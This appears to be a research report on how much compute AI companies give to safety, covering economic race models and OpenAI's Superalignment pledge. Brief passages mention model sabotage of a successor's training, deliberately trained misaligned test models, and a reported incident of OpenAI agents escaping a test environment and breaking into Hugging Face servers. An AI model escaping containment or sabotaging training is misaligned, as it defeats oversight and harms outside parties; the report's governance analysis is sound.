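The most questionable step in Gan's calibration is using the 40 percent estimate to work out how productive safety research is. The estimate was for a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it, which the AI Futures Project prefers partly because it would slow companies down late in the stretch. Gan treats the same 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the beginning, and so assumes that early safety research works very well. If such a pause would lower the risk only to 50 percent, the best twelve-step schedule leaves a risk of 58 percent; if the pause would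 lower it to 30 percent, the schedule leaves 43 percent. Early spending beats a constant share in both cases, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on an estimate made for a different policy.

The assumption that danger ends with the final stretch has an even larger effect on the totals. If the monthly risk from the final model continues afterwards and falls only as researchers learn more, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 99.98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 99.25 percent. If a quarter of that risk continues, the same share lowers the probability from 95.6 to 84.7 percent. The threshold for taking compute from capability research barely changes and never rises above 66.2 percent. Gan's comparisons between policies are therefore much more robust than the probabilities of catastrophe calculated for each policy.

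The model also has only one company, which obeys the regulator. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same baseline to three competing companies. If each has to give 25 percent of its compute to safety but can otherwise race, the risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. If they all follow a common limit on capability research, chosen to serve their joint interests, the risk falls to 4.1 percent. The final stretch would then last 69 months, far longer than the 12-month delay allowed in the single-company model because of a rival.

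That rival never acts in the single-company model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and keeps racing. Some rules that slow the leading country late, such as a cap on monthly risk, lower that country's own probability of catastrophe but raise the world's, because the follower can catch up when both have very capable AI. Minimum shares of compute avoid this by spreading the delay over the whole stretch. For a country that acts alone, this is another reason not to leave all the delay to the end.

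A regulator also has to set the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tries 13 cases, in which safety research is more or less productive, early knowledge loses some of its value, danger continues, or safety work also makes AI more capable (spillover). For each case, Gan compares a constant rule fixed in advance with the best constant rule for a regulator who knew which case was true. In the ten cases without spillover, the rule fixed in advance raises risk by at most 0.28 percentage points over the best one. The best division of compute hardly depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

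Gan assumes that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. If the regulator doesn't know about this spillover, the risk is up to 5.9 points higher than if it does, at the smallest budget and when customers can use all the freed chips. Little of that gap comes from the danger of faster progress, since spillover raises the risk only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent under the same fixed rule. Most of it arises because faster progress also brings customers better service sooner, which partly makes up for what they gave up, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could have required much more safety research on the same budget.

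In this exercise, knowing whether safety work has spillover is more valuable than knowing whether it is unusually weak, but it may also be harder to find out. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know more about their own work than regulators do and most research probably mixes the two.

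## Why competing companies spend too little on safety

In Gan's main model, one company obeys a regulator that wants to prevent a catastrophe. Real companies set their own safety budgets and may underfund safety even if their leaders care about it.

Competing companies spend too little on safety partly because each pays the full cost of its own safety research but gets only some of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies are worth $500 billion each and that a catastrophe would destroy all three. One company could spend $1 billion on research that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This would save each company $0.5 billion on average, or $1.5 billion across all three. Someone who owned all three would fund the research, but no single company would. The example also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

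A company that assigns chips and staff to safety also has fewer left to make its models more capable, so a rival may reach AGI first and take most of the market.

Gan estimates how much each problem matters when three companies race. At their racing speed, another month of delay would lower the total hazard by 0.083. A company that ignored the danger to its rivals and was impatient for profits, but did not fear being overtaken, would accept the delay for any reduction above 0.0075. Fear of being overtaken must therefore explain most of the racing. On average, it accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common limit, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75. These shares depend on the assumed strength of the contest, which Gan sets so that companies choose to put half their compute into capability research.

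### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

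Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, e and μ both equal 1, and neither team knows any team's capability, even its own. If both take full precautions, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about 0.01. It also adds a 1 percent chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut safety, and they keep cutting until it reaches 0.5. At that point a win is only half as likely to end well, so another percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.005, which equals the expected loss from the added risk.

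The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and each team is still as likely to win as it was with full precautions.

Now suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities. The leader can then be careful only if it has a comfortable lead. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the weaker team could score 0.7 by dropping all its precautions, so the stronger team can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the stronger team could raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

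Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases with μ = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
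| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60 percent | 72 percent | 67 percent |

Disaster is more likely when more teams compete and less likely when they are less hostile to each other, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to gamble. The risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a strong team that sees a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

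Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when skill matters far more than cutting corners (a high μ). If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

The percentages mean little, because the speed a team gains by giving up safety is an assumption of the model. The model's account of how teams behave has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. The experiment suggests that a company's safety budget may depend on its position in the race as well as on its leaders' attitude to risk, although playing a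 game is different from running an AI company.

### More companies and cheaper compute

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

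When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe win is worth 50 to a company, doom is worth −100, and AGI carries a 40 percent risk of doom whoever builds it. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. But if the company drops out and a rival builds AGI, the company still faces the risk of doom but can't win the prize, so its expected value is −40. Dziuda gave this explanation to UChicago Harris (2026). It may also explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions, since a rule that binds every company lets each one slow down without falling behind its rivals.

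Limiting companies' resources does not always help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because each company has less need to spend everything on speed.

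Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask a similar question about the price of compute. In their model,

performance = B × (capability compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a company does not cause a disaster. A and B are constants, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves, so a high θ means a high safety tax. Suppose α and β are both ½ and a company uses four times as much compute, divided between safety and performance as before. Its performance doubles. Its odds of avoiding disaster halve if θ is 2, but rise by 41 percent if θ is ½. For identical companies, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α ÷ β. If Cotton-Barratt is right that the safety tax rises steeply towards the end of the final stretch, the extra chips companies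 will have by then could make the race more dangerous unless the safety share also rises.

Jensen and colleagues also consider giving cheap compute to only one company. A large enough subsidy brings the risk close to zero, because no rival can compete, which lets the favoured company be careful. A small subsidy to a slightly more careful company can backfire, because its rival becomes less careful in order to keep up. These findings come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values and have not been proved in general.

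### When rivals hold back together

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot react to each other's choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed whenever they like. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, where a company's top speed is 1. When the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the risk grows as that company gets further above it. Each company cares only about its profit, which grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

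The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the companies as it is under the rising one. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the companies race.
- Between the two cutoffs, they may either race or keep to the safe pace together.
- Above (1 − g) × α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and racing forever is not.

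A company that races gains capability faster than the safe pace by 1 − g. If both companies race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g) × (α − β), because the rival's progress reduces the gain. Both would accept a hazard smaller than that. But a company that slows down while its rival races gives up the full (1 − g) × α, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is even higher.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard at 0.9. Two equally capable companies at the threshold would each earn 16 percent more by keeping to the safe pace forever than by racing forever. But neither can get there alone. A slight leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, earns 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed.

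In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a company that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, so the AI race is not the prisoner's dilemma people often call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, also rejects the label.

Companies can trust each other more easily when they can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a company can hide a new model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, which makes it harder to keep both at the safe pace. They suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could help. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capability has the opposite effect because teams set their precautions only once. They can use this knowledge to decide how many precautions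 to skip, but they cannot hold back while the rival does and speed up if it races. Real companies can adjust in this way, so openness seems more likely to help than to harm, provided that they learn about each other's progress quickly enough.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. The model can explain why companies might slow down to give safety research more time, but not why they would fund it.

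### What a society would spend

The economist Charles Jones asks what a society should pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models people who can either consume their income or spend some of it to lower a one-time risk of extinction about ten years away. At the best level of spending,

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

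Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 years of the average person's consumption at $56,000 a year. With a 1 percent risk and a cautious estimate of 0.01 for effectiveness, the formula gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent of national income.

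Jones's full baseline gives 15.8 percent a year. This result differs mainly because effectiveness is about 0.275 rather than 0.01. It falls to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk rather than half, and rises to 29.5 percent if people give some weight to future generations.

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values. The justified spending averaged 8.1 percent of income. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its income to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

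The model's weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. The baseline assumes that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the avoidable risk, and nobody has evidence for a figure like that. The model also covers every way of reducing the risk, so it does not show that AI companies could usefully spend all this money on research. The model is better evidence that a society with no concern for future generations could have good reason to spend a great deal. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and put the minimum at 1 percent of American income, or more than $310 billion a year.

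A company that used the same formula would get a much smaller answer. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that considers only its own value would count 1/3,400 of the loss if they all died. Its leaders presumably want to stay alive too, but they may think someone else will build the dangerous system if they don't. Jones concludes that the market will almost certainly underinvest in safety, and suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

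### Customers who want reliable products

Customers give companies a reason to spend something on safety, since few people would buy a fast self-driving car that often crashed. Jensen and colleagues give this as a case where θ is low or even negative, so a company gains little or nothing by neglecting safety.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this pressure in a supply chain. One developer sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the damage, so agencies pay for extra safety training. Competition generally makes them invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer can charge more for a safer model, but it has to bargain over the price and gets only part of the value it creates,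 so it may invest too little.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and customers probably put less pressure on companies to reduce them. A travel agency will soon notice if its chatbot invents refund rules, but it can't tell whether the model would sabotage its successor's training, and it has little reason to pay more for one that wouldn't.

Some customers dislike what companies do in the name of safety. Michael Dempsey, managing partner at the investment firm Compound, argued on LessWrong in 2026 (as mhdempsey) that safety had lost in the market because users revolted against preachy models and faster companies won them over. A commenter objected that he used "safety" for quite different things. Lecturing users does not make a model safer against a loss of control, and a company can stop the lectures without changing its alignment research. Dempsey replied that safety teams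 do affect the product in all these ways. That may be true inside a company, but the distinction still matters for judging which work customers will pay for.

### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes that competition can also improve safety. In what it calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a good safety practice, and rivals follow because customers, staff and governments come to expect it. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger precautions to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months.

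However, a company gives up little by publishing a framework and a great deal by moving a tenth of its compute to safety. Theoretical models disagree on whether rivals would follow. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to a slower, safer course leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds that when one company slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and that under other assumptions about the prize they might not slow at all.

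The commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Dempsey notes that Anthropic later removed a provision for a hard pause from its 2023 policy, and attributes the removal to the company's wish to keep up momentum. Rivals who see a company drop a demanding promise have less reason to match its next one. The race to the top could therefore plausibly spread visible practices that take few resources, but it is doubtful that it would raise the safety share.

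### Researchers who could leave

Skilled researchers are scarce, and many of them care about safety. A company that neglects it may lose them to a competitor, as OpenAI lost several safety researchers in 2024. The threat is stronger if capability researchers also care about safety, because losing the people who build its best models would hurt a company most.

Dempsey thinks safety researchers' threat to leave is the last real constraint on the companies, and that it will soon weaken. The threat works only if the company cannot easily do without the person. If AI can already do 40 percent of a junior safety researcher's work, and the share keeps rising, the threat loses force. He expects safety researchers to stay scarce for perhaps 12 to 18 months. The companies are also preparing to sell shares to the public, and he expects them to care less about pleasing researchers and more about pleasing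 shareholders. He thinks people who want to build safety into contracts, insurance and regulation have about a year to do it. Dempsey is an investor and describes himself as a non-researcher. He knows how shareholders put pressure on companies, but has no inside view of how AI companies treat their safety staff.

Dempsey's example of staff pressure at its strongest is from 2026, when hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk anyway, and OpenAI got the contract. Dempsey doubts that staff would ever organise on that scale over something as technical as how much compute a line of safety research gets.

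One commenter objected that companies fund safety mainly to keep their star capability researchers happy. If so, automating safety research would not change the balance, which would shift only when AI replaces those researchers, and the safety problem must be solved before then. Another argued that safety researchers have no leverage now, because they would be using it if they did, and doubted that safety research will still matter once AI can do such a complex job alone. A third called the claim that safety researchers have no leverage "really, really false" and said they could do plenty.

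Dempsey's argument also conflicts with his claim in the same post that safety is the work least likely to be automated, because people have to stay involved in checking machines. If so, partial automation could make researchers who mainly run experiments easier to replace and leave more of them looking for work, while those who can tell whether a result is sound would become harder to replace, since each would be responsible for far more AI labour. The TASTE results, in which most models did no better than guessing at choosing between safety proposals, suggest that researchers with this judgement still had bargaining power in 2026.

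Staff can also act together without resigning. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing that September, and that the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. The order of events doesn't prove that the employees changed their leaders' minds. But they asked for a rule that would apply to every company, which an employer can agree to without falling behind its competitors.

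## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans, and it promised a share of its compute for the problem. The promise applied only to OpenAI, and it came three years before AI company employees asked for a rule that would bind every company. Its outcome is the best available evidence on whether a promise is enough to make a company fund safety research while it is in a race.

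### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new team. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one and that 20 percent of compute was "not a small amount".

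The team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. This was an early version of the plan that Cotra later described. The team first needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, for example by having other AI systems help judge them. They would then automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings in the trained model. To test their methods, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the methods detected them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

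The promise covered only compute "secured to date", which made it much smaller than it sounded. In an invented example, OpenAI has 100 chips in the first year and doubles that number every year, reaching 800 in the fourth. If it keeps 20 chips for alignment each year, alignment's share falls from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth. Over the four years, alignment gets 80 of the company's 1,500 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year), or 5.3 percent. A promise of 20 percent of all compute would have given it 300 chip-years.

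Even 80 chip-years is a generous reading. One person familiar with the team told Fortune's AI editor that OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. As Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports, the team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. With the same invented stock of chips, those readings give alignment the following shares of OpenAI's compute:

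| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chip-years every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 chip-years every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 chip-year a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

On the last reading, the team could go three years with almost nothing while OpenAI kept its word.

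"Secured" is ambiguous too. If OpenAI had 100 chips running in July 2023 and contracts for 300 more, a fifth could mean 20 chips or 80, depending on whether the contracted chips counted. Few people outside the company would have noticed these ambiguities. The South China Morning Post, for instance, reported that the effort would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute power.

### What the team received

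The team lasted ten months. In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's researchers could also request extra chips, known as flex compute, between budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

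The team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. According to one source, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever stayed on the payroll until the following May but never returned to work. The sources told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win compute for it. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources agree that the team had to argue for its chips like any other team, although a public commitment of a fixed amount should have made that unnecessary.

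Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team and told its remaining members, about 25 people, that it would reassign them.

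Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and described their own approach to safety, which put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. Many safety researchers would defend that choice, and Anthropic makes a similar argument for studying frontier models. But OpenAI had created Superalignment because it expected its current methods to fail on systems much smarter than people.

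### OpenAI's defence

In July 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), asked for the current percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a figure.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company continued to uphold the promise, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) summarised as 20 percent of computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon added in his letter that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this the next day in a post quoted by NDTV, promising at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts throughout OpenAI.

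These versions differ materially from the original. The letter changed "four years" to a "multi-year period" and "superintelligence alignment" to "AI safety". Altman's post also dropped the reference to compute secured by July 2023. Taken literally, that made the promise far larger, since it would apply to all of OpenAI's growing stock of chips. It seems more likely that he was abbreviating the promise than that he had raised it (to 300 chip-years in the example above).

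### Weighing the two accounts

The text of the pledge supports OpenAI on one point, which is that it could have kept its promise without giving the whole 20 percent to Leike and Sutskever's team. OpenAI described the Superalignment team as its main bet in basic research but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. The wording of the promise therefore does not support counting every kind of safety work towards the 20 percent. If ordinary product safety counted, OpenAI could have met the target partly with work it was already doing.

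A broad definition makes the promise very easy to keep. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring may well be worth the extra compute, but it is part of operations, not research. In the invented example, monitoring a workload of 100 chips would take 20 more. By the fourth year, that workload would use only an eighth of OpenAI's chips, yet monitoring it would take as many chips as the most generous reading of the pledge requires, even if OpenAI ran no alignment experiments.

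The evidence that OpenAI kept the team short of compute is strong. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they said they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time did threaten the shares of former staff who criticised it. Leike and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, have said much the same under their own names. Saunders told a Senate committee in written testimony that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024). In its reply to the senators, OpenAI defended the promise but did not say what the team had received.

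It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. The two accounts are compatible, because the company could have refused the team's requests while giving chips to alignment work elsewhere, or while planning to provide most of the compute later. The pledge runs until July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI still has time to keep it.

The team's plan needed vast amounts of compute only once it had an automated alignment researcher, which nobody had in 2023. That is a reasonable argument for spending late, but it doesn't explain the refusals well, because the team was requesting chips for experiments it wanted to run at the time. The promise was also for a fixed amount of compute, which shrinks relative to capability research the longer OpenAI waits. The four years end eight months before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, so if that target is right, the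 pledge will expire at about the time such a researcher could first make full use of it.

So OpenAI probably broke the promise as most people understood it, and may not have broken the one it wrote down.

Without figures, outsiders must decide how far to trust Altman's word. In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation reported that people close to him had privately questioned whether he could be trusted to run the company. It drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, that alleged a pattern of deception, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever was not a neutral observer, since he had voted to fire Altman and had led the team that got less compute than it was promised. The memos give outsiders good reason to ask for records of how much compute the team received, but they are weaker evidence than those records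 would be.

### Records that would settle it

OpenAI presumably has most of what an auditor would need, starting with a list of the compute it had secured on 5 July 2023, including any contracts for later delivery. Internal documents from that summer should show which work the company meant to count and when it planned to provide the chips. OpenAI's 2024 letter is accurate if those documents describe a company-wide safety budget, but if they describe a budget for superintelligence alignment, OpenAI changed the terms in the letter.

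The auditor would then compare the quarterly budgets with usage logs, which should show how many chip-hours each project actually consumed:

share of pledge delivered = compute used for superintelligence alignment ÷ compute pledged

Both quantities would need adjusting for the quality of the chips, since newer chips do more computation per hour. The flex requests would show whether the team asked for less than its share or asked for more and was refused. Project labels would also need checking, because a company under pressure to reach 20 percent has a strong incentive to label borderline projects as safety research.

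Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for publishing nothing, because OpenAI could report the compute it gave to safety research as a percentage of its July 2023 compute without revealing how many chips it had then or has now.

In November 2026 OpenAI took a step that could make this kind of audit easier. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes on-site work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. This work does not require them to look at how OpenAI divides its compute, but assessors already working inside the company would be well placed to do so.

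### Where the safety researchers went

Dissolving a team doesn't by itself reduce the amount of safety research. Suppose a team of 25 works on aligning future models. Five people resign, and the company moves the other 20 to new teams, where 15 continue the same research and five start testing current products. The company has lost five employees, but research on future models has lost ten people. If all 20 had continued the same research, it would have lost only the five who resigned.

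The best figures on safety staff leaving OpenAI come from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who did governance research at the company from 2022 until April 2024. In August 2024 he told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who had left included the cofounder John Schulman and the researchers Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo didn't think they had coordinated, and described people "individually giving up".

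He had left OpenAI before many of the others and relied partly on friends who still worked there for his count. He also seems to have followed one group of people over time, so his count leaves out any safety researchers OpenAI hired to replace them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record on safety, but didn't provide a count.

Some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, Kokotajlo said, and other staff continued to work on the safety of current models. The departures reduced OpenAI's capacity for safety research, though not necessarily the field's. Leike went to Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reports, and Sutskever founded an AI company. A researcher who takes the same problem to a rival may even get more chips for it. But each departure also deprives OpenAI of someone who could have argued for safety research internally,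 and the Superalignment team's experience after November 2023 suggests how much such advocacy can matter.

### The teams that followed

OpenAI reorganised its safety work several more times. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years, and the company moved the rest of his AGI Readiness team into other teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He said he left partly because of restrictions on what he could publish.

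OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to Gizmodo, and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new post of chief futurist. Achiam resigned in July. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, left the same month, and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who took the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader.

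The merger could help or hurt safety research. Safety researchers may find it easier to get frontier models and chips when they belong to the research organisation, and Glaese's background is in alignment. But a leader responsible for both safety and capability research can settle a conflict between them before anyone more senior hears of it. The compute budgets would show which effect is stronger.

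OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI had described the change as "streamlining", according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. A spokesperson then denied that the company had disbanded the team, and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

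Constantin (2026) notes in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides mostly agree on the facts. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team. On this evidence, the change was a reassignment, but it could still weaken the work because some risks span more than one subject. For example, an incident weeks earlier involved both hacking and a loss of control, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

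The departures of 2026 are easier to classify. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. The departure of so many leaders in one summer is a serious loss of experience, but the number of researchers could still have risen over the same months. OpenAI's announcements about its reorganisations don't show whether it did.

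In October 2026 OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports both accounts, but neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell which account is right.

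Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers fear that the affair will discourage their former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, the public will also find it harder to learn how OpenAI divides its compute, since nearly everything it knows about the Superalignment team's share came from people willing to talk.

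## How much compute and staff companies give to safety

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research during one week in July went to safety research. OpenAI gave no comparable figure when it defended its 20 percent pledge. Anthropic's figure depends heavily on what it counted as safety research, because much of the work inside an AI company makes models both safer and more capable. This makes it hard to judge whether 6 percent is as low as it sounds for a company with Anthropic's reputation.

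### Where safety research ends and capability research begins

An early attempt to deal with this overlap came from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They warned that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and argued that researchers should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. The balance can be written as a ratio:

safety-to-capabilities ratio = level of safety ÷ level of capability

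Suppose a model scores 50 for safety and 100 for capability on invented scales, a ratio of 0.50. A method that raises safety to 55 and capability to 101 improves the ratio to 0.54. A second method raises safety more, to 60, but worsens the ratio to 0.46 because it also raises capability to 130.

The ratio is useful for thinking about a finished piece of research, but it is hard to use when accounting for compute. Safety has no agreed scale, and nobody knows how a project will affect safety or capability until it is over. A company that wants to report how much compute it gives to safety needs a rule for classifying jobs as they run.

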